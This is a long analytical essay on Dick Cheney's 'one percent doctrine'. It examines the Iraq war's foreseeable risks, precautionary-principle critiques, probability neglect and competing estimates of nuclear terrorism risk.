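Before the war, the CIA warned that a cornered Saddam might help Islamist terrorists carry out a WMD attack as a last chance for revenge. The agency made this judgment public in a letter to Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, on October 7, 2002, the day Bush spoke in Cincinnati. The same judgment appeared in that month's intelligence estimate.

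The letter also included declassified testimony from a closed hearing. Senator Carl Levin had asked an intelligence official how likely Saddam was to start an attack with WMD if he did not feel threatened. The official thought the likelihood was low for the foreseeable future. Levin then asked how likely Saddam was to use chemical or biological weapons if the United States attacked first, and the official answered, "Pretty high, in my view."

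These answers concern somewhat different events, since Saddam might have used chemical weapons on advancing troops without giving any to al-Qaeda. But they matter to the argument for war. Suppose Iraq had a 1 percent chance each year of helping terrorists attack an American city if left alone, and a 5 percent chance if invaded. The invasion would have concentrated five years of risk into a few weeks. A supporter could answer that the risk would then be over. That is a fair reply if containment would otherwise have lasted for decades, but it means accepting a higher chance of catastrophe in the short term.

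Cornering Saddam was more dangerous if he was as reckless as officials believed. Kenneth Pollack, who argued for war, called him "unintentionally suicidal" because Saddam misjudged his chances so badly. Miller called this an odd description of a man who had outlasted four American presidents.

Saddam used no WMD and gave none away, because he had none. Their absence removed both the main benefit of the war and one of its worst dangers. Stern and Wiener point out that the danger of weapons reaching terrorists would have been greatest if the governments' claims about Iraq had been true.

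### Terrorism

In February 2003 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for ministers, judged that al-Qaeda and its associates were by far the greatest terrorist threat to Western interests and that military action against Iraq would heighten it. The committee also warned that if the regime collapsed, chemical or biological materials might be more likely to reach terrorists. A parliamentary committee revealed these judgments later that year, and Chilcot's inquiry published the assessments in 2016. Blair told the parliamentary committee that there was obviously a danger of provoking the very thing he wanted to prevent, but that he could not let this fear leave open the possibility of a future link between terrorists and WMD.

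American intelligence agencies concluded in April 2006 that the Iraq war had become a "cause célèbre" for jihadists and was winning supporters for their movement. They listed the war as one of several factors behind the movement's spread, along with older grievances and the slow pace of reform in Muslim countries. They also said that fewer people would want to carry on the fight if jihadists leaving Iraq seemed to have failed, and the White House used this to argue for staying in Iraq.

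In *The Iraq Effect* (2007), Peter Bergen and Paul Cruickshank compared fatal jihadist attacks in the 18 months after September 11 with those in the three and a half years after the invasion. Attacks rose from about 28 a year to about 200, and deaths from about 500 a year to nearly 1,700. Most of the increase was in Iraq, so adding these deaths to the war's death toll would count many people twice. Outside Iraq and Afghanistan, attacks rose by about a third and deaths by about 12 percent.

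That is still an increase, but a much smaller one, and the earlier period is so short that a few attacks could change the comparison. The increase does count against what Stern and Wiener call diversion, the argument by some of the war's supporters that the fighting in Iraq was drawing in jihadists who would otherwise have attacked other countries. If that had been the main effect, attacks elsewhere should have fallen. Stern and Wiener worried instead that Iraq would train people who later attacked Europe. Jihadists did bomb trains in Madrid in 2004 and London's transport system in 2005. The United States has not had another attack on the scale of September 11, but nobody can say how much the war helped prevent one, if it helped at all.

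The invasion's worst consequence, the rise of the Islamic State, took a decade to appear. Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a Jordanian militant who was in Iraq before the invasion, built one of the insurgency's most violent groups and swore loyalty to bin Laden in 2004. The occupation authorities helped him by disbanding the Iraqi army, which left hundreds of thousands of trained men without work. After Zarqawi's death in 2006, his successors renamed the group the Islamic State of Iraq. American troops and Sunni tribes nearly destroyed it, but it recovered, expanded into Syria during the civil war there, and captured Mosul in 2014. The coalition had left Iraq more than two years earlier, and several of its members had to return.

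The invasion was probably necessary for this to happen, because it is hard to imagine Saddam's police letting Zarqawi's group grow as it did. But it was not sufficient, since the Syrian war and the Iraqi government's treatment of Sunnis after 2010 also mattered a great deal. No forecaster in 2003 could have seen the whole sequence, but an official could have foreseen the first step, that occupying a Muslim country would attract jihadists.

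### Looted explosives and nuclear material

The invasion created one danger that could have been avoided. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had put seals on 380 tons of high explosives in Iraq, partly because such explosives can set off a nuclear weapon. It specifically warned the United States to guard them. After the invasion, the Iraqi authorities reported that thieves had taken them all.

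Satellite pictures also showed that people had dismantled entire buildings that housed precision equipment. Joseph Cirincione and colleagues (2004) reported that looters had stolen enough radioactive material for a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radiation, and perhaps biological material too. Nobody is known to have built such a bomb from it. But the war, which was fought to keep dangerous materials away from terrorists, left some of the most dangerous materials in Iraq unguarded. Ordinary planning could have prevented that at little cost.

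### Iran and North Korea

Stern and Wiener feared that Iran and North Korea would rush to arm themselves to deter an American invasion. North Korea's official statements are consistent with that fear. In April 2003 its government said Iraq showed that disarming through inspections invites war, and that only a powerful deterrent could prevent one. It tested a nuclear device in 2006, but it had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, before the invasion, and its programme was much older. The war therefore at most strengthened a decision it had already made.

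The evidence on Iran points partly the other way. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing a nuclear weapon in the autumn of 2003, mainly because of international pressure. Fear of being the next target may have been part of that pressure, since American troops were next door in Iraq. But Iran kept its ability to enrich uranium, and expanded it once the Americans were bogged down. The war doesn't seem to have frightened either country into disarming, and it is hard to show that it caused either to arm.

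### Afghanistan and the next warning

The war in Iraq used troops and attention that could have gone to Afghanistan, where the people responsible for September 11 had been. The journalist James Fallows, whom Stern and Wiener quote, found no evidence that Bush and his closest advisers ever talked systematically about this tradeoff. Admiral Mike Mullen, the most senior American officer, told Congress in December 2007, "In Afghanistan, we do what we can. In Iraq, we do what we must." The United States then had roughly six times as many troops in Iraq as in Afghanistan. The Taliban recovered during those years and retook Kabul in 2021. Sending more troops to Afghanistan earlier might have prevented this, or only delayed it.

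Stern and Wiener also predicted that a false alarm over Iraq would make it harder to win support when a later threat was real. Something close to this happened in August 2013, after the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus. The British Parliament voted against military action, and David Cameron, the prime minister, said the memory of Iraq had poisoned public opinion. The chemical weapons were real this time, although a strike on Syria might have been a mistake for other reasons.

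### How much could anyone have foreseen?

Many critics were right to oppose the war but wrong about how it would go badly. Ramesh Ponnuru makes this point in *National Review* about the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposed the invasion. A Cato paper from 2002 accepted that Iraq was pursuing WMD and warned that Saddam might use them if he thought he was finished. It included a paragraph on how hard Iraq would be to stabilise but mostly stressed how fiercely the regime would resist. Cato's *Top 10 Reasons Not to Do Iraq* likewise warned of Iraqi missiles carrying WMD to the Kuwaiti and Saudi oilfields. Ponnuru says that almost nobody foresaw how quickly the Iraqi state would disintegrate. He concludes that governments should hesitate to start wars because nobody can tell how they will go.

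Some supporters of the invasion agreed that war was unpredictable. *Preemption in Iraq* (2003), published by the Washington defence think tank CSBA a month before the invasion, called any war "a risky proposition". It still found a strong case for this one because Saddam took risks that American officials would consider reckless.

Ponnuru's claim is too generous to the governments. In 2002, Nordhaus described a long occupation, expensive reconstruction and lingering resistance, and estimated what they would cost. Blair told Chilcot's inquiry that the difficulties in Iraq after the invasion could not have been known in advance. Chilcot replied that no hindsight was needed, because officials had explicitly identified the risks of internal strife, Iranian interference, regional instability and al-Qaeda activity in Iraq before the invasion.

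## Does the rule also forbid the actions it demands?

Applied consistently, the one percent doctrine often forbids the drastic responses its supporters want, because those responses also carry a small chance of catastrophe. The ways to avoid this result either abandon the doctrine or greatly narrow it. In practice, people tend to apply the rule to the danger that already worries them and ignore the others.

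### The argument

The inconsistency arises on the strongest reading of the doctrine, and the argument runs as follows:

1. A government must treat any chance of catastrophe of one percent or more as a certainty when choosing what to do.
2. If it doesn't respond to a threat, there is at least a one percent chance of catastrophe.
3. If it does respond, there is at least a one percent chance that the response will cause a catastrophe.
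4. So it must treat both options as certain to end in catastrophe.
5. It must not choose an option that is certain to end in catastrophe.
6. So it must not respond, and it must not fail to respond.

Whether the third premise is true depends on the response. It is probably false of Tenet's trip to Islamabad, since few people would have put the chance of a visit causing a disaster as high as one percent. It was true of invading Iraq, at least if the CIA's warnings about a cornered Saddam were right. The rule therefore works best for small responses, which are easy to justify without it, and tends to contradict itself when the response is a war.

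Cass Sunstein made the general form of this argument before the Iraq war. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2002) argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle lead "in no directions at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids all of them. Sunstein doesn't object to spending money to guard against a small chance of disaster, and compares sensible precautions to smoke alarms and seatbelts. When Suskind's book came out in 2006, Sunstein noted on his blog that Cheney seemed to endorse the same principle as environmentalists.

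Sachs, a law professor who defends the strong principle, replies that it allows some risk and takes tradeoffs into account. In his view, it makes companies research and justify the risks they impose on other people. That may answer Sunstein's objection, but it doesn't help Cheney's case, because a government that starts a war also imposes risks on other people and would have to justify the war under Sachs's version.

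The philosopher Neil Manson identified more exactly where such rules go wrong. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains his view that every version of the principle has three parts: a kind of damage, a standard for how much must be known about its cause, and a remedy. In Cheney's rule, the damage is a catastrophic attack, the standard is a one percent chance, and the remedy is whatever the government would do if it were sure.

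Manson mainly criticized a version he called the "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require the remedy. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. Critics of the wager reply that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, any remedy might itself lead to catastrophe.

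One percent is a stricter threshold than mere possibility, so officials applying Cheney's rule can at least dismiss far-fetched objections. But Turner and Hartzell point out that the more evidence a precautionary rule requires, the less useful it is when evidence is missing, which is when people want such a rule. An official who has to show that a chance is one percent rather than a tenth of that needs the analysis Cheney wanted to do without.

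A defender could also dispute the fifth premise. If both options count as certain catastrophes, the government can still choose the smaller catastrophe. This reply brings the doctrine close to maximin, the decision theory rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Maximin does give a verdict, but it can be a terrible one. Suppose there is a one percent chance of an attack that would kill 500,000 people, and the only way to prevent it has a 20 percent chance of setting off a war that would kill 400,000. A government that treats both the attack and the war as certain will act, because 400,000 deaths are fewer than 500,000. Acting would prevent 5,000 expected deaths but cause 80,000.

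The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists the only conditions under which the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin. One is that nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence, which may well have been true of al-Qaeda and Pakistan. But the option maximin selects must also guarantee an acceptable outcome, and a major war doesn't.

### Three ways out

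The most natural way to avoid this contradiction is to compare the probabilities. If an attack has a one percent chance of happening and the response has a five percent chance of causing something equally bad, the government should not respond. This is sensible, but it brings back the analysis that the rule set aside, and the one percent threshold no longer affects the decision.

A defender might want to compare probabilities only when both dangers reach one percent, but the answer would then again depend on a difference too small to measure. If the attack has a one percent chance and the response has a 0.9 percent chance of causing an equal catastrophe, only the attack counts as certain, so the government must respond. If the second figure rises to 1.1 percent, the comparison applies and the government must not respond.

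Cheney's defenders could instead count only harms done by enemies. His remark was about an attack, and Bertram (2008) observes in *The one per cent doctrine* that the doctrine seemed to cover only catastrophes with "a military, security or terrorist dimension". There is some reason to give harms done by enemies extra weight, since enemies can notice which threats a government ignores and exploit them. But that doesn't seem to justify giving no weight to the people a government kills by mistake. Most people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, which suggests giving the harms a government causes more weight than those it fails to prevent.

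Counting only enemy attacks doesn't remove the inconsistency, because a response can provoke enemies to attack. If invading Iraq had at least a one percent chance of leading Saddam to give weapons to terrorists, the rule still forbade the invasion.

The best way to keep the rule from forbidding the actions it demands is to limit it to responses that carry no serious risk of catastrophe themselves. Manson concludes, as quoted in a student essay (jzhao.xyz's *Final paper for PHIL321*), that a possible catastrophe can't compel anyone to impose a remedy unless they know that the remedy won't lead to a catastrophe. Nobody can know this for certain about any measure, so a workable version would have to require that the chance of the remedy leading to catastrophe be below one percent, and somebody would have to estimate that chance.

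The limited rule is consistent, and it would allow investigations, inspections and better port security. It would rule out most wars, and so exclude the responses that made the doctrine controversial. Following it can also waste a great deal of money. In the earlier example, inspections saved 3,000 expected lives, worth 19.5 billion dollars at 6.5 million dollars a life. Officials who treated the attack as certain would value the same inspections at 1.95 trillion dollars.

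### Doing "the Cheney thing" on climate

In December 2009 the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman proposed applying Cheney's rule to global warming. Hackers had just published emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and sceptics were using them to cast doubt on the science. Friedman argued that the remaining uncertainty was a reason to act (*Going Cheney on climate*, 2009, reprinted in the Cayman Compass). He wrote that he buys insurance when a problem has even a one percent chance of happening and is irreversible and potentially catastrophic.

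He then compared two mistakes. If Americans built a clean-power economy and climate change turned out to be a hoax, they would pay more for energy for a while but end up with cleaner air and less dependence on oil dictators. If they did nothing and climate change was real, life could become "a living hell". *The precautionary principle and climate change* (2009), a post on the blog Climate Shifts, supported the argument and held that the side benefits justified action whether or not warming was real.

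Friedman's case was better than the rule he borrowed from Cheney, because he counted the costs and side benefits of acting, which the rule doesn't require, and thought the chance of catastrophe was much higher than one percent. Insurance is also a poor analogy for the doctrine. A family with a one percent chance of losing a $300,000 house might reasonably pay somewhat more than $3,000 to insure it, but a family following the doctrine would treat the loss as certain and pay up to $300,000.

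His critics mostly replied with Sunstein's argument. In *Climate Change and the Non-Sensical Precautionary Principle*, Lambert (2009) wrote that money spent on cutting emissions can't also pay for sea walls in Bangladesh or HIV drugs in Ethiopia, and that making energy more expensive makes poor people poorer. He accepted that the cuts might still be worthwhile, but said Friedman's principle couldn't show it. Ilya Somin, another law professor, complained that Cheney had ignored the dangers of anti-terrorist measures just as environmentalists ignored those of climate policy (quoted in Kiesling, *Somin and Lambert on the Responsible Use of the Precautionary Principle*).

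John Miller of National Review, quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, turned the rule around. He said there was a greater than one percent chance that climate regulation would impoverish the world and achieve nothing, so the same logic told people not to buy Friedman's insurance. Miller's conclusion is no better supported than Friedman's, but the rule supports it just as well. The danger that someone starts with decides the result:

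| Starting danger | What the rule demands | Danger left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorists get Iraqi weapons | Invade Iraq | A cornered Saddam uses or shares them |
| Catastrophic warming | Cut emissions at almost any cost | Poverty from expensive energy |
| Economic ruin from climate policy | Don't cut emissions | Catastrophic warming |
| Modified crops damage ecosystems | Ban the crops | Hunger that the crops could have reduced |

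The most detailed reply came from the policy analyst Jim Manzi, in *Tom Friedman Has a Standing Invitation to My Weekly Poker Game* (2009). He cited forecasts by the UN's climate panel that the world would warm by about 3°C by 2100, and that 4°C of warming would cost between 1 and 5 percent of global output. He also cited an estimate by William Nordhaus, the economist who had forecast the cost of the Iraq war, that an ideal worldwide carbon tax would bring a net benefit of about 3 trillion dollars, or 0.2 percent of the present value of future output. Manzi thought the political deals needed to pass such a tax would probably cost more than that.

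These are 2009 figures, and many later estimates of the damage are higher. Measuring harm by economic output also hides a lot of suffering. One of Manzi's readers cited the statistician Nate Silver's point that some countries with tens of millions of people produce so little that wiping them out would barely change global output.

Manzi had a stronger argument about competing dangers. He listed a regional nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and genetically engineered weapons as threats at least as realistic as runaway warming, and warned that people can buy so much flood insurance that they can't afford fire insurance. He thought the best case against him came from the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued that the chance of extreme warming, even 20°C or more, was high enough to justify expensive action now. Manzi replied that the UN panel's forecasts gave no measurable probability to anything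 close to that. The two men were now disagreeing about how likely the catastrophe was, which doesn't matter under the one percent doctrine.

### Torture and the ticking bomb

Jeremy Waldron showed in the London Review of Books that the doctrine would also permit torture. Many people who oppose torture make an exception for a "ticking bomb" case, in which a prisoner knows where a nuclear bomb is hidden in a city and will reveal it only under torture. The exception assumes that interrogators know all this in advance. Waldron thinks that is fanciful, but under Cheney's rule they wouldn't need to know. If torture would be right when they were certain, the rule would also make it right when there was a one percent chance that the bomb existed and the prisoner knew where it was.

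Even a weak suspicion can reach one percent. Suppose there is a one in three chance that a bomb exists. If it does, there is a one in three chance that this prisoner knows where it is. If he knows, there is a one in three chance that torture makes him tell the truth, and if he does, a one in three chance that the police arrive in time. The chance that all four hold is 1 in 81, or about 1.2 percent. Interrogators following the rule would torture an average of 81 such prisoners for each bomb they stopped.

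Someone who accepts torture in the certain case can avoid this conclusion by rejecting Cheney's rule. Waldron also takes the conclusion as a reason not to engage with the ticking bomb story at all. Gordon Ross wrote to the London Review in reply that even Waldron had conceded too much by calling such cases "mostly imaginary". He asked whether anyone knew of a single real case in which an hour or two of waterboarding had stopped an attack.

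Waldron's argument is about what the doctrine would justify. The United States tortured captured al-Qaeda leaders, including Abu Zubaydah in 2002, but Waldron doesn't show that interrogators or their superiors were following Cheney's rule.

### Why one danger fills the view

Sunstein argues that many people find strong precaution helpful, even if it forbids everything, because they usually look at only some of the risks. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* he suggests several reasons for this. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and many believe that nature is basically kind. They worry more about dangers that come easily to mind (the availability heuristic) and overlook the wider effects of the measures they support. They also tend to react to how bad an outcome would be with little regard to how likely it is (probability neglect).

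The experiments on probability neglect come surprisingly close to Cheney's rule. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) describes a study in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. They asked others about a chance of losing 20 dollars instead. Zeckhauser and Sunstein then asked Harvard law students how much they would have to be paid to accept a shock after class. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the shock would go ahead if their price was below the amount on offer.

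| Median answer | 1% chance | 99% or 100% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment to avoid losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Payment to avoid an imagined shock | $7 | $10 |
| Payment demanded to accept a shock | $50 | $50 |

People paid 18 times as much to avoid a near-certain loss of money as to avoid a one percent chance of it, but less than one and a half times as much when the threat was an imagined shock. The typical Harvard student demanded the same payment for a one percent chance of a shock as for a certain one, and so treated one percent as a certainty.

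The Harvard result is weaker than it looks, because only 12 students priced the certain shock and 23 the unlikely one. Students demanded an average of about $1,283 for the certain shock and $661 for the unlikely one, though a few very high answers raised the averages. The difference was not statistically significant, but a real difference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

In another experiment, Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked 67 Harvard law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the question used only the word "cancer", students offered an average of 59 dollars to remove a risk of one in a million and 241 dollars to remove a risk ten times as large. When it described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, they offered 212 and 250 dollars, so the tenfold difference in risk had little effect on their offers.

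Real events can have the same effect as a vivid description. A presidential commission expected the radiation released in the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident to cause less than one case of cancer. But *The China Syndrome*, a film about a narrowly avoided nuclear disaster, had come out the same month, and the public reaction helped stop the construction of new American nuclear plants for about 30 years. Zeckhauser and Sunstein think the coal and oil plants built instead surely caused many more health problems. When a sniper was shooting people around Washington in October 2002, some residents drove long distances to buy petrol in Virginia, and the extra driving almost certainly put them in more danger.

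Dangers without a vivid recent example tend to get too little attention. Anonymous Liberal pointed out that experts had warned for decades that a strong hurricane would breach the levees around New Orleans. The chance that this would eventually happen was far above one percent, but the Bush administration was badly unprepared when it did in 2005.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein think probability neglect was one of several causes of the Iraq war. Their experiments can't show what Cheney was thinking, and he named the probability and said it shouldn't affect the response, so he hadn't simply overlooked it. The experiments may better explain why his listeners found the idea sensible ten weeks after September 11. They could easily picture another attack, but few could picture a civil war in Iraq.

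Sunstein (2007) made the same kind of argument in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, noting that the Iraq war had already cost the United States more than it expected the Kyoto Protocol to cost. He thought Americans were doing a rough mental cost-benefit analysis, in which fighting terrorism brought large benefits soon and cutting emissions brought them very little. Memories of September 11 and probability neglect distorted this analysis. So did outrage, because people get angry at terrorists more easily than at carbon dioxide. One study that Zeckhauser and Sunstein cite found that outrage affected people's reactions to radiation almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did.

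But self-interest may explain some of the contrast. According to Waldron, Sunstein defends the American refusal to ratify Kyoto on the grounds that the costs to the United States would be high and the worst effects of warming would fall on other countries. A voter who reasoned that way could have judged the probabilities correctly and still refused to pay. Sunstein expected Americans to support strong climate measures only if the measures came to seem cheap, or if something like a salient disaster convinced people that they had a lot to gain in the near future.

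## When is a small chance of a catastrophic attack enough reason to act?

A small chance of a catastrophic attack is almost always enough reason to investigate and often enough to pay for guards, locks and inspections, but rarely enough to go to war. How high the chance must be to justify action depends on the measure, and analysts' estimates of the chance of nuclear terrorism have differed by a factor of thousands.

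### The case for acting on weak evidence

Cheney had a reason besides fear to act early. Terrorists hide their plans, so a government that waits for proof may get it only when the attack happens. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Matthew Bunn (2006), a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, explains why he thinks a nuclear plot would be especially hard to catch late. The material for a bomb fits in a briefcase and gives off little radiation, and a small group could do the rest of the work in an ordinary machine shop. The material's owners at least know where it is before anyone steals it.

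Deterrence is weak against people who are willing to die and have no country to retaliate against, as the White House argued in 2002. Stern and Wiener note, however, that such people may still fear disgrace or exclusion from heaven. Nobody could undo the damage from an attack. Bunn estimates that one terrorist nuclear bomb would cost 4 trillion dollars, including some of its effects on the rest of the world.

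Intelligence agencies had also often underestimated weapons programmes. In January 2004 the political scientist Peter Feaver listed eleven cases in which a programme was more advanced than American intelligence had thought. His list, published in Outside the Beltway's *Feaver on WMD*, runs from the Soviet Union in 1949 to Iran and Libya in 2003, and includes Iraq in both 1991 and 1995. Pollack recalls in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* that he was working at the CIA when its analysts made the first of the two mistakes about Iraq.

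Feaver's list is good evidence that agencies can miss things, but it can't show how often an alarm is justified, because every country on it had a programme. A fair count would also include suspected programmes that turned out not to exist, and Feaver mentions only one possible case, Iraq in 2003.

Analysts who remember such a list may also overcorrect. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general whom Stern and Wiener cite, thought this had happened in Israel after its intelligence services failed to foresee the 1973 Yom Kippur War. In his view, analysts learned that a bleak assessment was safer for them, because they would be treated as heroes if it proved right and people would be too relieved to complain if it proved wrong.

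Still, people tend to ignore rare disasters until one happens. According to Stern and Wiener, the United States had not made aviation security a priority before September 11 because nobody had hijacked an American airliner since 1986. An official who insists on taking a one percent chance seriously can correct for this tendency.

These arguments support the mildest of the three readings of Cheney's rule, that an agency should investigate an unlikely lead as hard as a certain one. They also support cheap protection against undetected plots. They don't support going to war, because they don't account for the harm a war would do. Terrorists' secrecy is even a reason against a drastic response, since a government that knows little about a plot is more likely to attack the wrong people.

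### Could anyone know that the chance was one percent?

No analyst gave Cheney the one percent figure, and it is hard to see how anyone could have calculated it. Terrorists have never set off a nuclear bomb, so there is no past rate to start from. Forecasters have had to rely on their own judgement, ask other experts, or guess the probability of each step in a plot and multiply them.

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, relied on his own judgement when he wrote in a 2004 book that terrorists would "more likely than not" explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world within ten years. Allison (2018) explains in *Nuclear Terrorism* that he added this forecast because early readers told him people in Washington would want to know how likely an attack currently was. He then bet colleagues 51 dollars against their 49 that such an attack would happen by the end of 2014. In 2018 he made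 the same forecast for the decade ending in 2024, attributed it to his "gut", and admitted that he might have slipped from analysis into advocacy.

For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, published in June 2005, Senator Richard Lugar asked 85 experts on weapons and security to estimate the chance of various attacks anywhere in the world. Their average estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years was 29.2 percent. The median was 20 percent, which suggests that some very high answers pulled up the average. The question also covered attacks by governments, though 79 percent of the experts thought terrorists were more likely to carry one out.

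*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects later writers' responses to the survey. Some found serious weaknesses. The experts were not a random sample, and Lugar's office refused to release their individual answers. Carl Bialik of The Wall Street Journal argued that arms experts naturally overstate risk because doing so makes their expertise more valuable. Graham Allison was one of the 85 experts, so the survey is not independent of his forecast. Some accounts also misreported the results. Lugar had put the combined risk of nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks at up to 70 percent over ten years, but one headline announced a 70 percent chance of nuclear terrorism.

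Bunn tried to show his working. He supposed that two terrorist groups in the world were capable of a nuclear plot, and that each had a 30 percent chance of making a serious attempt in a given year. A group could get a weapon or its material in four ways:

| Route | Share of attempts | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% |
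| Black market | 30% | 20% |
| Gift or sale by a government | 20% | 5% |

Multiplying each route's share by its chance of success, and adding up the results, gives a 20 percent chance that an attempt obtains a weapon or its material. Bunn gave a successful group a 40 percent chance of ending up with a working bomb and then a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating it. The chance that one attempt ends in an explosion is therefore

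0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

With 0.6 attempts a year, this gives a probability of about 3.4 percent a year, or 29 percent over ten years. Bunn says the match with Lugar's average is a coincidence.

He called his numbers "one plausible estimate" and invited readers to substitute their own. The known attempts in his evidence suggest a 10 to 20 percent chance that a given group makes an attempt each year, not the 30 percent he used. With those lower figures, his model gives a ten-year risk of 11 to 21 percent. He chose 30 percent to allow for attempts that nobody detected.

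John Mueller also multiplied odds, using twenty obstacles that a terrorist group would have to overcome. Even with a fifty-fifty chance at each, the group would get past all of them about once in a million tries. Michael Levi, another specialist, showed how much the result depends on the inputs. With ten obstacles and an 80 percent chance at each, a group would succeed about 11 percent of the time.

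Bunn's estimate of the chance that an attempt succeeds is 56,000 times Mueller's. If a successful attack causes a loss of 4 trillion dollars, the expected loss per attempt is 224 billion dollars on Bunn's figures and 4 million dollars on Mueller's.

Neither number is very reliable. Mueller's calculation treats the obstacles as independent, but a group that has overcome the first ten is probably unusually capable, and one that fails may try again. Bunn's calculation reduces most of the difficulty of building a bomb to a single guess of 40 percent. Nobody could have told Cheney whether the chance over a decade was 1 percent, 10 percent or 0.01 percent.

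### What the quiet years show

Both of Allison's deadlines have passed without a nuclear attack. Other forecasters' deadlines have also passed, including that of the physicist Richard Garwin, who in 2007 put the chance at 20 percent a year. A writer at Arms Control Wonk (2007) thought Garwin's estimate was about ten times too high.

| Forecast | Period | Chance of an attack | Chance of a quiet period if the forecast was right |
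| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allison, 2004 | To the end of 2014 | 51% | 49% |
| Lugar survey average | 2005 to 2015 | 29% | 71% |
| Bunn | 2006 to 2016 | 29% | 71% |
| Garwin | 2007 to 2017 | 89% | 11% |
| Allison, 2018 | 2015 to 2024 | 51% | 49% |

After the first deadline passed, Allison defended his forecast by comparing it to a coin weighted 51 to 49 in favour of heads. One toss that lands tails is very little evidence about how the coin is weighted, and he thought it would take a lifetime of decades without an attack to prove him wrong. That's roughly correct by the usual statistical standard, since five such decades in a row would have a 3 percent chance if his odds were right.

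But a government can choose between forecasts without proving one of them wrong. If Allison was right, the chance of two decades without an attack was 24 percent. If the true risk was one percent a decade, it was 98 percent. Someone who first thought the two forecasts equally likely should now give Allison's a probability of about 20 percent. Benjamin Friedman made a similar point about terrorists inside the United States, saying that absence of evidence is evidence of absence, "but not proof".

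Bunn thinks there may have been no capable nuclear terrorists before the late 1980s. Nearly 40 years without a nuclear terrorist attack since then make a steady chance above about 8 percent a year hard to believe. But that record doesn't help us distinguish a chance of 1 percent a year from one of 0.01 percent, because the absence of an attack would be unsurprising in either case.

Forecasters can also say that their warnings worked. Allison asks whether the world was lucky or lowered the odds of an attack, and there is some evidence that it lowered them. Governments removed all weapons-usable nuclear material from more than a dozen countries and shut down or converted over 50 research reactors, and the United States killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders. This explanation is reasonable, but a forecaster could offer it after any decade without an attack.

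Near misses are better evidence. By 2005 the International Atomic Energy Agency had recorded 18 confirmed seizures of stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so thieves could obtain the material. As far as Bunn could tell, none of the known thefts had come close to a sale to a real buyer, though competent smugglers may go undetected.

The other forecasts in Lugar's survey are harder to score. The average estimate for a nuclear attack within five years was 16.4 percent, so an attack probably wouldn't happen. A writer at Arms Control Wonk (2009) was therefore a little unfair to joke that December that 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year" for the five-year estimates to hold up. The experts also gave a chemical attack a 30.5 percent chance within ten years. The Syrian government's use of sarin in 2013 arguably counts as one, though the experts were mainly worried about terrorists.

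### Rules that could replace Cheney's

The simplest replacement is the standard test of expected loss, with extra weight for catastrophes. Bunn calculates that even if the chance of nuclear terrorism were only one percent over ten years, the expected loss would be 4 billion dollars a year, enough to justify spending a lot on guards and locks. Over the decade, the expected loss would be 40 billion dollars, or 400 billion if a government counts catastrophic losses ten times as heavily. Even the larger sum is far below the 2.89 trillion dollars that the Costs of War project estimates for the cost of the wars in Iraq and Syria.

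The test also helps choose between measures. Bunn supposes that better security halves the success rate of thefts, makes black-market purchases 40 percent less likely to succeed, and discourages a fifth of attempts. The ten-year risk then falls from 29 to 14 percent. If wars or threats instead stopped every government from supplying terrorists, and nobody turned to theft as a result, the risk would fall only to 28 percent by his figures. Bunn thinks governments are very unlikely to give away such a weapon, because investigators might trace it and the retaliation would destroy them. Someone with Mueller's low estimate would want to spend much less. But Benjamin Friedman, another sceptic, thinks the chance of terrorists stealing and using a finished weapon is close to zero and would still probably spend more on securing weapons and their components.

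In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Cass Sunstein argues that governments should consider the expected loss from very unlikely disasters and may pay something extra for safety, as people do when they buy insurance. He calls this the catastrophic harm principle. Under his second principle, when nobody can estimate the probabilities, a government may sometimes aim simply to eliminate the worst outcome, but only after considering the expense and risks of doing so. Guarding nuclear reactors is easy to justify on these principles, but a war usually isn't, because it could have catastrophic outcomes of its own.

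Under his irreversible harm principle, a government should be willing to give something up to keep its options open while it learns more. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a laboratory is building a bomb for terrorists, and that the bomb would kill 100,000 people. Bombing the laboratory would end the threat but start fighting that kills 10,000. Doing nothing would lead to an expected 20,000 deaths, so bombing looks like the right choice.

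Suppose inspectors could find out in six months whether the site is a real weapons laboratory, and that if it is, there is a 10 percent chance of an attack before then. If the government waits and bombs only a real laboratory, the expected number of deaths is 0.2 × (0.1 × 100,000 + 0.9 × 10,000), or 3,800. Waiting is the best choice unless the chance of an attack before the inspectors finish is above about 44 percent.

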